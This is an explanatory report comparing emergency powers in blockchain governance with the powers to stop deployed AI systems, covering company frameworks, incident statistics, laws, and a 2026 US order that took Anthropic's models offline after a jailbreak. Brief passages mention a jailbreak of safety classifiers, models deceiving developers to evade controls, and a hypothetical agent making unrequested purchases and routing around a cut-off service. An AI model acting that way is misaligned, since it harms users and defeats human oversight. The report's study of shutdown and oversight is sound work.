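| Weakness | Safeguard | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes take effect at once | Timelock | The full delay, even for an urgent repair |
| Too few independent signers | Higher threshold and separate employers | More people to reach |
| Signers can't verify what they approve | Independent check of the transaction's content | Little for a familiar pause, but hours or days for new code |
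| Approvals never expire | Time limit on each approval | Members must sign again if one is late |
| One country can pressure many members | Spread of jurisdictions | Some members are always asleep |
| Members don't answer | Drills and removal of inactive members | None during an emergency, but regular work beforehand |
| Only one member suspects deception | Right of any member to delay | One mistaken member can hold up a repair |

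Crowell recommends delaying major actions by 24, 48 or 72 hours. At Drift, even a 24-hour delay would have given the other three members time to notice that someone was replacing the administrator, if an alert had reached them. But the same delay would leave a known bug open to thieves for a day. A council can avoid most of this conflict by pausing immediately and delaying any change in who is in control, since a project rarely needs a new administrator within minutes. The main exception is when a thief has stolen a member's key. The council could then suspend the key immediately and wait before adding a replacement, though it would be a member short in the meantime.

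A delay can also help after a theft. A safety mechanism at Wormhole, a bridge between blockchains, held up two of the Drift thieves' transfers for nearly four months, until late July. The two transfers were worth about $5 million at the prices Drift used when it listed the stolen assets, less than 2% of the total stolen. An honest customer would have found such a long delay hard to accept.

How long an independent check takes depends on what members are checking. They can study a standard pause transaction in advance and recognise it within minutes in an emergency. But they have to read new code, and Arbitrum's members typically take at least a day over an action. The second check must also use different software from the first, or the same tampering can falsify both.

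Letting approvals expire causes little trouble for a council that can gather signatures quickly, but Anza, which develops software for Solana, notes that companies holding assets for customers may need longer than Solana's usual two minutes to produce a signature. Brooks (2026), in *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit*, reports a proposal to abolish durable nonces, though not before May 2027 and only once a replacement is available. A council could set a one-day limit, which would give members in every time zone a chance to sign. The Drift thieves had their second set of approvals by March 30 and used them on April 1, so a one-day limit would probably have forced them to deceive the members again.

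Changing keys regularly has a similar effect, and Lewellen's guide suggests doing it three or four times a year. The change to Drift's council canceled the first approvals but delayed the thieves only briefly, so changing keys is a weak substitute for an expiry date.

Spreading members across countries makes it harder for one government to control a council. On a 9-of-12 council, no country should have more than three members, because four can block any action that needs nine signatures. Spreading members out also makes nine signatures harder to collect quickly. If the twelve are split evenly among three equally spaced time zones, the eight who are awake while one zone sleeps are one signature short. An upgrade therefore always requires waking someone, although a pause that needs only three signatures does not.

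Letting any one member delay a proposal would have been valuable at Drift, unless the thieves had fooled all five. Buterin proposed such a right for withdrawals, and it could also apply to administrative changes. However, a thief who controls one member could use the delay to obstruct a rescue, so no proposal should be delayed more than once, and pauses should not be delayed at all.

Drift's successor, Velocity, has since used a narrower stop. According to Solana Compass, Velocity stopped new deposits and sign-ups on October 31, 2026 to keep out money stolen from Binance, while withdrawals and open trades kept working. A project can reasonably order that kind of pause quickly and on limited evidence, because a mistake turns away new customers for a while but doesn't trap anyone's money.

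## How projects plan to remove a council's powers

Rollup teams often describe their council as "training wheels" that will come off once the proof system has matured. Without a public test of maturity, a team can delay removing the council indefinitely. In *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels* (2022), Buterin worried that teams might talk about the future trustless version of a rollup and keep quiet about who controls it now, so he proposed three stages to show users how far each rollup had progressed. L2BEAT turned the stages into a rating in June 2023 and has changed the rules several times since.

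### The three stages

| Stage | Who decides the rollup's results | When the council can overrule them | Exit window for other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operators, or a council majority | At any time | None required |
| 1 | The proof system | At any time, with 75% of signatures | 7 days, for changes made without the council |
| 2 | The proof system | Only after a fault provable on the chain | 30 days |

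A Stage 0 rollup may have a working proof system, but a simple majority of the council can override it, so Buterin calls the system "advisory only". At Stage 2, even upgrades that a DAO has approved must wait 30 days.

A provable fault occurs, for example, when a rollup runs two proof systems written by separate teams and they contradict each other. Given the same batch of transactions, one proves that a user has 5 ether, and the other proves that the same user has 500. At least one must be wrong, and a contract on Ethereum can detect the contradiction without identifying which. The council gets its emergency power only after such a fault is detected. Buterin would let the council only choose between the two answers, while L2BEAT allows an immediate upgrade to fix the bug. A single proof system also has a provable fault if someone gets it to accept two contradictory proofs. The rollup Polygon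 zkEVM had an "Emergency Mode" for that case.

Under this rule, the council's signatures have no effect at Stage 2 until the contradiction is on the chain. The code therefore settles one of the questions Perez asks about any power to stop, which is what evidence justifies using it.

The rule also excludes most of what councils have done. Arbitrum's council could not have taken the KelpDAO thief's ether at Stage 2, because Arbitrum's proof system was working correctly and the thief's balance was correct. In October 2025, the council changed a memory setting before the fault had caused any disagreement. Under the rule, that change would have had to wait 30 days while the problem was publicly visible.

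In the 2022 discussion, someone asked what would happen if an attacker found a bug that could drain a rollup within days. The answer was "Then we're screwed, and that is a risk that we have to take." The reasoning was that if a well-meaning majority of voters can replace the code quickly, so can a hostile one.

A proof system can also fail by rejecting true results. The Scroll Security Council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2025-08-08* (2025) reports that a bug of this kind delayed withdrawals from the rollup Scroll in August 2025 but put no money at risk. The council promptly installed a fix. Buterin's 2022 proposal would have given a rollup's council control if no valid proof arrived for seven days. L2BEAT's Stage 2 rule mentions only bugs that the chain can adjudicate, and its example is a pair of contradictory proofs.

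### The walkaway test

L2BEAT's stricter condition for Stage 1 took effect in July 2025 after a six-month grace period. Under it, only a failure of at least 75% of the council should endanger users. Some projects met the condition by giving a few council members a routine job. On Starknet, for example, three of 12 members can take over from the operator. Kinto, a rollup that has since lost its Stage 1 rating, let only its council challenge false results, so all eight members would have had to stay silent for a theft to succeed. Kinto's approach formally met the condition but left users depending on the council every day.

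L2BEAT noticed that more projects were choosing such arrangements and fewer were improving their proof systems. In late 2025 it proposed that the Stage 1 condition must hold "even if the Security Council is permanently inactive". Under this requirement, called the walkaway test, users should still be able to withdraw their money if every council member disappeared, and nobody should be able to steal it, unless the code has a bug. The council could still take emergency actions and make upgrades, but it would have no part in ordinary operation.

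L2BEAT reported that Arbitrum One, Base and OP Mainnet already passed. On Scroll, a small multisig could pause the chain indefinitely. Scroll had given a minority of its council the power to lift the pause, but a pause could become permanent if the council vanished. L2BEAT suggested making pauses expire automatically, as Optimism's do.

In December 2025, *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, a post on Starknet's forum, objected that Stage 1 had always assumed an honest council majority, and that surviving without any council belonged in Stage 2. It also argued that users should worry more about the sequencer, which orders transactions, than about an absent council. L2BEAT favours forced transactions, which let a censored user submit a transaction through Ethereum. But these are slow, and a lending application can sell a borrower's collateral within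 seconds. The post therefore proposed that Stage 2 require both forced transactions and several independent sequencers. The existing Stage 2 rules would move to a new Stage 3, "protection from a malicious security council".

The point about speed is valid for borrowers, who can lose their collateral while a forced transaction waits. But it doesn't answer L2BEAT's complaint, because the walkaway test concerns whether users can leave at all. Starknet also stood to lose its rating under the new rule unless it changed its design. A stronger objection, which L2BEAT acknowledged, is that under the test Stages 1 and 2 would differ only in who can upgrade the code. That may be less of a defect than Starknet's side suggests, because whoever can upgrade the code can also do nearly everything else a council could do.

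### Tighter rules on code, looser rules on time

In February 2026, L2BEAT's *New Stage 1 requirements for L2 proving systems* began requiring projects to publish the source code of their proof systems and instructions for using it to reproduce what is on Ethereum. Otherwise, users can't tell whether the proof system they have read about is the one that secures their money. The trading rollup Lighter would have failed this requirement because it had not published the source code of one of its verifiers.

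In April, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* shortened the minimum challenge period for optimistic rollups, which had been seven days. These rollups accept a result unless someone disputes it during the challenge period, and withdrawals wait until the period ends. Six of the seven days allowed for the worst case, in which most of Ethereum's validators suppress the challenge and the rest of the community has to organise a fork to exclude them. The remaining day was for the dispute itself.

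L2BEAT dropped that worst case for Stage 1 because Stage 1 users already accept a more likely danger, a council that can change the code immediately. The new minimum wait is five days, which allows four days for network failures and one day to outbid a censor who bribes validators. L2BEAT estimates that a defender offering a fee of about $14 million could get a challenge through within a day against an attacker prepared to spend $100 billion. Stage 2 rollups must still wait seven days.

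Base's *Faster Withdrawals* describes how Base cut its waiting period to five days for withdrawals backed by one proof and kept it at one day for those backed by two different kinds of proof. Users get their money sooner, but a rollup that relaxes its other protections because it has a council will have to restore them before it can remove the council.

### When removing the override makes a rollup safer

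Taking away the council's override helps if the council is more likely to fail than the proof system is, and hurts if the reverse is true. Buterin's post of May 2025, the source of the 10% failure figure for council members, turns this into a calculation. Let q be the chance that the proof system fails. With a 4-of-7 council at Stage 0 and a 6-of-8 council at Stage 1, the chances that the rollup fails are:

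Stage 0: 0.2728%

Stage 1: 3.809% × q + 0.0023%

Stage 2: q

At Stage 0, the rollup fails if four of the seven council members fail, whether or not the proof system works. A Stage 1 rollup can fail in two ways. The first term covers the case where the proof system breaks when at least three of the eight members have also failed, leaving too few to correct it. The second covers the case where six members fail and force a false result themselves. At Stage 2, the model gives the council no role.

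If q is 1%, the rollup has a 0.27% chance of failing at Stage 0, 0.04% at Stage 1 and 1% at Stage 2. It would be about 25 times as likely to fail at Stage 2 as at Stage 1.

The crossing points on Buterin's graph can be calculated from his figures. Setting the first two expressions equal gives q = (0.2728% − 0.0023%) ÷ 3.809%, or about 7.1%, so Stage 1 is safer than Stage 0 whenever the proof system's chance of failing is below that. Setting the last two equal gives q = 0.0023% ÷ (100% − 3.809%), or about 0.0024%, so Stage 2 is safest only if the proof system has less than about one chance in 41,000 of failing.

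The second figure depends heavily on the 10% assumption:

| Chance that each member fails | Stage 1 beats Stage 0 when q is below | Stage 2 beats Stage 1 when q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% | 0.00004% |
| 10% | 7.1% | 0.0024% |
| 20% | 15.8% | 0.15% |

Doubling the members' failure rate from 10% to 20% makes the standard for Stage 2 more than 60 times easier to meet. Nobody knows the true rate to within a factor of two, so a project can't use the calculation to decide when to move to Stage 2.

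Experience can't show that a proof system meets the standard either. If q is a yearly risk (Buterin's model doesn't specify a period), it would take about 41 years of operation without a failure to be 95% confident that q is below 7.1%. Several rollups sharing the same code could accumulate those years between them, but 0.0024% would take about 123,000 years. A team that claims to have reached that level must be relying on audits, mathematical verification or several proof systems at once.

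### Why correlated failures favour earlier removal

In the model, council members are independent, but Buterin says they aren't. In an early draft translated by ChainCatcher, he concludes that shared failures make Stages 0 and 1 less safe than they appear in the model, so a rollup should enter Stage 2 earlier.

Suppose the whole council has a one in a thousand chance of failing together, perhaps because the same false screen deceives every member, and that otherwise the members fail independently as before. Stage 2 then becomes safer than Stage 1 earlier, once q falls below about 0.11%, roughly 44 times the previous limit. The boundary between Stages 0 and 1 stays at 7.1%, because both stages fail if the whole council does.

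Buterin also argues that a rollup could move to Stage 2 earlier by combining several proof systems. If two of three must agree, and each has an independent 1.9% chance of failing, the chance that at least two fail is also about 0.11%. With both changes, Stage 2 requires three fairly good proof systems instead of one nearly perfect one. A council would still be useful for breaking ties.

But the same doubt about independence applies to the proof systems. OtterSec (2026) examined six of them and found a way to make each one accept a false result as true. All six check proofs by the same basic steps, so three teams working from the same literature could make the same mistake. If two proof systems agreed on a false answer, the council would have no contradiction to act on.

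Buterin thinks the numbers almost never justify Stage 0, but he also warns against rushing to Stage 2, especially if that takes effort away from work on the proof system. He thinks L2BEAT should show each rollup's stage alongside how thoroughly its proof system has been audited. L2BEAT agrees that its stages measure decentralisation and says a team could easily launch "a very unsafe but Stage 2 project".

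### Few rollups have reached Stage 2

*Keeping L2s Honest* (Christopher, 2025) reports that six projects had made the upgrades needed to meet the stricter Stage 1 rules by early August 2025. *Which Ethereum L2s are Stage 1 or Stage 2 rollups?* (Seidl, 2026) found that still only a handful were at Stage 1 and very few at Stage 2 as of May 2026. L2BEAT's April update listed five optimistic rollups at Stage 1: Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet, Ink and Unichain. Aztec, a rollup that keeps transactions private, was at Stage 2 in October. Most of the others were at Stage 0.

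Stage 1 rollups hold most of the money. L2BEAT's *Value Secured* put the total in rollups at $30.6 billion on April 4, 2026, with Arbitrum One and Base holding about 85% of it. Their councils can still change the code without notice.

Seidl attributes the slow progress to caution, because proof systems are among the most complex software ever released and a bug can cost users everything. Bugs in two projects support this explanation. According to L2BEAT, OP Mainnet's proof system went live on June 10, 2024, and the Optimism Foundation had to switch it off by August 16 because of bugs. Scroll's council made another emergency upgrade in February 2026, after an outside researcher reported that the prover skipped a check on certain inputs. For those inputs, the rollup's ordinary software returned 0 and the prover returned 1.

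Scroll handled that second bug in a way that would be hard to copy at Stage 2. According to Scroll (2026), its developers wrote the fix in a private copy of the code and published it only after the council had installed it. A 30-day exit window would have given attackers time to study the change and work out the bug. If a project has two proof systems, a friendly researcher might be able to deliberately make them disagree, which would allow the council to act, but only if the second system doesn't have the same bug.

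The exit window is an obstacle for the largest rollups too. L2BEAT credits Arbitrum One with only 10 days for routine changes, and Optimism gives users none. A 30-day wait would slow every improvement, including changes needed to keep up with Ethereum. Arbitrum's token holders would also have to give up a power that they mostly approved of and have used to recover stolen money. The model includes none of this, since it counts only failures of the council and the proof system.

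### Aztec's unlimited exit window

Aztec is an example of a project without an override. In June 2026 its token holders froze the rollup's code by revoking ownership of its contract, as The Defiant's *Aztec Reaches L2Beat Stage 2 After Governance Revokes Rollup Contract Ownership* reported. Improvements now come as a new version alongside the old one. Token holders can vote to make the new version official, but they can't change the version people are already using. L2BEAT's *Aztec Network* lists the exit window as infinite because no upgrade can affect users who stay on the old version.

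In March, Aztec disclosed a critical flaw in version 4 of its proof system. Nobody could repair that version in place, so a notice told people with money in Aztec's applications to withdraw it during the exit window, by June 25, The Defiant reported. The flaw's details would become public once version 5 went to a vote, putting any remaining money at risk.

Version 5 became official on July 14. Aztec Network said an AI-assisted audit found a critical flaw in that version too on July 27, and it announced the flaw on August 7. The flaw could let someone prove false results. The proposal for version 6 reached the chain in mid-October and could take effect on October 26 at the earliest, so Aztec's developers knew about the flaw for about three months while nobody could patch the contracts. L2BEAT displayed a prominent warning about the danger and kept the Stage 2 rating, which was consistent with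 its rules.

Leaving may also be harder than the infinity sign suggests. If Aztec's operators refuse to process a withdrawal, the last resort is an escape hatch that lets someone outside the regular group publish transactions. Candidates must put up 332 million of Aztec's tokens, about 3% of the supply, and then wait for a random draw held roughly every three days. A censored user without that many tokens depends on an honest candidate to publish the withdrawal, and L2BEAT finds no guaranteed maximum wait.

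Anyone who stays in an abandoned version has no protection. In June, thieves drained about $2 million from each of two older Aztec systems that the company had retired in 2022 and 2023. The second theft used that system's escape hatch, a function meant to help users withdraw, according to Protos' *Aztec Network hit by second hack this week*. After the first theft, Aztec Labs said it held "no admin keys or control over the system", according to Coin Insider. That was true, and the lack of control had been a selling point for years, but it also meant that Aztec's developers could not intervene.

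These losses were much smaller than the thefts at Drift and Bybit, and a council might not have acted quickly enough to prevent them. But they suggest that a project should get users' money out before it gives up the power to pause.

### Ending a power by date, condition or renewal

Developers call the end point of these plans ossification, in which a system gradually becomes impossible to change. *LDO+stETH dual governance*, a discussion on Lido's forum, warns that a project may be unable to adapt to changes in its underlying network if it ossifies too early. L2BEAT's *Methodology & Framework* lists an announcement and call for feedback on ossification, which had received six replies by October 7, 2026.

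A rule that ends a power is called a sunset, and the simplest kind sets a date. Users know exactly when the power will end, and the keyholders can't postpone it. Balancer, the exchange that lost money to an attack in November 2025, used this method. Each pool of assets had a limited period during which it could be paused. By the time of the attack, that period had expired for the oldest pools, while newer ones could still be paused. This method relies on the assumption that a pool is safe once it has survived for long enough, but an unnoticed bug doesn't go away with age.

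A condition fits the purpose better, since projects keep a council because they doubt the code. L2BEAT's stages are conditions of a sort, but meeting them doesn't automatically end a council's powers. A project moves to Stage 2 when its team and voters choose to, and if they never do, they miss out only on a better rating. An automatic condition would need something the chain can measure. Time without a known failure is easy to measure, but as the arithmetic above shows, it is weak evidence that the code is as safe as Stage 2 requires. Auditors' judgement would be better evidence, but someone would have to choose the auditors.

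Under a third arrangement, a power lapses unless someone renews it. ENS's first council worked roughly this way. After two years anyone could remove its power to cancel proposals, so ENS DAO had to hold a ballot if it wanted a successor. Lido's single-use pause button also expires unless the DAO replaces it. Aztec applies the idea to individual actions. It still has a nine-member council that can block penalties against the rollup's operators, and five members can suspend all penalties for three days at a time. They can renew the suspension as often as they like, but they must sign again each time.

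A renewal requirement means that people who want to keep a power have to act, whereas a condition for removal leaves it to those who want to end the power. Under renewal, a useful power may lapse because too few people vote. Arbitrum's 2024 vote on its council's threshold nearly failed because of low turnout. Voters may also renew a council every time without examining it closely, especially if nothing has gone wrong.

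Some projects give up a power without any such rule. StakeWise, which issues tokens backed by staked ether, used its administrative control over those tokens to recover $20.7 million of them from the Balancer attacker. It then moved to give up that control. Holders had seen that someone could take tokens out of an account, and StakeWise evidently decided that this was too much power to keep, even though it had worked. Arbitrum's council kept its equivalent power and used it again six months later. If another thief takes StakeWise's tokens, the project probably won't be able to recover them, but owners also won't have to worry about who has administrative control.

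MakerDAO retired a different sort of power, an emergency shutdown that let holders of enough of its governance token close the whole system permanently. People with DAI could then claim a share of the collateral. The shutdown was a defence against bugs and against a hostile majority of voters, but it also allowed a minority to end a healthy system that nobody could restart. Retiring it removed that risk, but also removed the last remedy against voters who acted against DAI's holders.

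Balancer and Aztec had difficulties because they lost the ability to stop or repair a system that still held people's money, while StakeWise was worried about a power to take money. A project could reasonably give up these powers at different times, starting with seizures and instant upgrades, which can do the most damage if misused. A short pause that expires does much less harm, so the project could keep that power until the last large deposits have left or there is stronger evidence that the code is safe than a few years without incident.

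## Who can shut down a deployed AI system today

A blockchain project can give up the power to stop its own code, as Aztec did, but the provider of a hosted AI model can't do the same, because it runs the model itself. The provider is therefore the only body that can always stop the model, and usually the only one that can do it within minutes. Governments can sometimes order a provider to act, but few laws specify when. The US government used an export law to force two leading models offline in June 2026.

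### What companies control

Because an AI agent also acts through programs and services outside the model, someone could halt it in several places. Perez lists six, which different firms control:

| Where to stop it | Who usually controls it | What a stop there leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued may go ahead |
| Links to tools and services | Company using the agent | The agent's program may find another route |
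| Server running the agent's program | Company using the agent, or its cloud host | Someone can restart the program elsewhere |
| Servers running the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests already sent |
| Chips | Chip maker or regulator | Export rules govern who buys chips, not how they run |
| Electricity | Utility or data centre | Past actions stand, and logs may be lost |

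If a travel company's agent starts buying tickets nobody asked for, the model provider can refuse to generate more instructions, but purchases already on their way may still go through. The travel company can cut the agent off from one payment service, but the program may then try another. Stopping any part of the system won't recover money already spent. Perez found no law in force that covers the server running the agent's program, the chips or the electricity.

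The large AI developers have published safety frameworks describing what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Most of the promises concern whether to develop or release a model. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in some circumstances. Google DeepMind would withhold a model from release if it posed an unacceptable risk. OpenAI promises to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached that level in cybersecurity, so it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and continued development under those rules.

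Perez found nothing in these three frameworks about halting a model that people are already using. Microsoft's older standard, from 2022, comes closer to covering this. Developers at the company must describe how to roll a system back or turn features off, and how long the change takes to reach every user. If evidence shows a system isn't fit for its purpose, one of their options is to discontinue it.

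A company can stop a model without having promised to. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch, after it began producing racist messages. But without a written commitment, outsiders don't know who in the company would decide or how serious the problem would have to be.

Two commitments do apply to running models. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks to society become unacceptable, though each company judges that for itself. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) of the most severe kind. A mitigation could be a new filter, so this isn't a promise to take the model offline. Anthropic also announced a team to monitor reports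 around the clock.

Board committees have even less authority over shutdown. In September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends four layers of control at each company: internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and does not mention halting an AI system, so a committee might recommend a shutdown but gets no power from the accord to order one.

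### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents, and Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it, so the 972 include a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, although a federal investigation followed.

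The other 241 incidents did involve a stop:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

The automatic cutoff, which is closest to what people imagine when they hear "kill switch", was the rarest.

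The database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented all harm would seldom appear in it. Elem and Talmon's collection of blockchain incidents has the same bias. Some harms are also over too quickly for anyone to react. The 80% figure therefore doesn't mean that people fail to stop four-fifths of dangerous AI systems.

In 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system and didn't, so these are the clearest missed stops. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle. Perez attributes 506 of these failures to a lack of legal authority and 126 to technology that nobody had built.

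That split depends heavily on Perez's rule of coding deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, even though no technology can reliably screen for them in advance. The result was reversed for systems that act with little supervision, where 30 of 35 cases lacked the technology. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence of how easily anyone could stop the agents companies are deploying now.

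The two language models' answers matched in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements by rules fixed in advance, then rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the answers had matched and changed five. The finding that most incidents had no stop seems robust, since resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise that share to about 86%. The division between legal and technical gaps is much less certain.

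### Stop powers in law

Perez surveyed forty governance instruments and found seven with binding stop requirements: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and a California law on labelling AI content. Perez counted enacted laws even if they were not yet in force. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The others mainly concern a service or a customer's right to use it.

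The EU's AI Act gives most of the immediate power to shut down an AI system to private parties. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients to treat first, a use the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the supplier to build the system so that the hospital's human overseers can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state. Under Article 26(5), if the hospital has reason to think the system endangers patients, it must suspend its own use and inform the supplier and the regulator. Other hospitals can keep using the system until they, the supplier or the regulator act.

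No public authority may directly shut down a deployed AI system. A national regulator can require the supplier to fix, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and a recall can include disabling it. But the regulator may give the supplier up to 15 working days to comply, which is too long in a fast-moving emergency.

Article 93 lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind on which many such systems run. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez found no other binding stop provision that applies to the model itself.

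The Act can also put the duty to stop a system on a company that can't stop it. If a business rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, it takes over the legal role of provider. The company that made the underlying model and still runs it then only has to cooperate with the new provider and give it information and reasonable technical access.

Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization explicitly provides for emergency shutdowns. The head of any central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate one "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might order a company to use a function it was never required to build. It is also unclear which agency would take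 charge, since so many hold the power. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides the responsibilities most clearly. Under Article 12, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system and notifying the authorities. Government agencies can also require a suspension or recall on their own initiative. But both provisions depend on a serious incident, so Article 12 is little help when someone spots a danger before an incident occurs.

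China's 2023 rules let regulators suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct illegal content or the case is serious. Its 2026 rules on human-like chatbots require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. In California, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the feature that labels content as AI-made, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

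No American law written for AI lets an official stop a running model. California and New York require developers to report certain dangerous incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, but these reports don't give either state the power to interrupt the model. American regulators can halt operations in particular industries. California, for example, suspended Cruise's driverless taxi permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. To stop a general-purpose model, officials have had to look for a law written for another purpose.

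### The June 2026 order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

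Two accounts of June 12 differ but could both be true. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without explaining it. The models were still available at 5:21 p.m., when the Commerce Department's letter arrived, and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

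In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prohibited Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It would last "until further notice", and violations would carry criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

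Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A blockchain project would have done the equivalent if it had been ordered to freeze some accounts and had paused all of them. Axios's *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

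### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that officials were reportedly worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

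*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest public defence of the order, which came from David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar. He said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, turning to export controls only when Anthropic refused. Another official told Axios that the government didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos.

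Anthropic disputed the facts. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the jailbreak had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic also argued that no company can make a model impossible to jailbreak, and that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users, no developer could release a new model.

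The company also objected to the procedure. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The letter gave no details of the security concern. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable before its release and approved it.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion. But the US official told Axios that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the Commerce Department's AI testing body) and the National Security Agency had judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate.

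The public evidence supports Anthropic on the narrow question of what the jailbreak revealed, but it doesn't settle whether the safeguards were strong enough. Even a minor jailbreak could be a sign that someone would soon find a serious one. Officials may also have had evidence that they didn't publish. If they had none, this was probably a wrongful stop, and a damaging one given how many people used the model.

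### Whether export law allowed it

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public rulemaking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about goods and technology that might reach foreign military intelligence.

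Mayer Brown, a law firm, considered both uses novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and for years it had told companies that using software remotely was not an export. Fable's users never received the model's weights. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law covered it. Rozenshtein, a law professor, nevertheless found the legal basis plausible, particularly for controlling the weights or specific dangerous outputs. A ban on all foreign access was harder to justify unless Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

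An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick had acted at the president's direction, so officials needed no independent body's agreement to take the models offline.

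### The terms of return

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on June 30, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

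By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, under the settlement, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. It separately promised the government earlier access to some new models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

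Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal. Perez is more positive about how access returned, which happened in stages and depended on evidence of a repair.

The order also influenced companies that had not received one. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't optimal. Europeans had lost access to Fable because of a decision in which no European government had a say. Some European lawmakers called America's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

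### The AI Kill Switch Act

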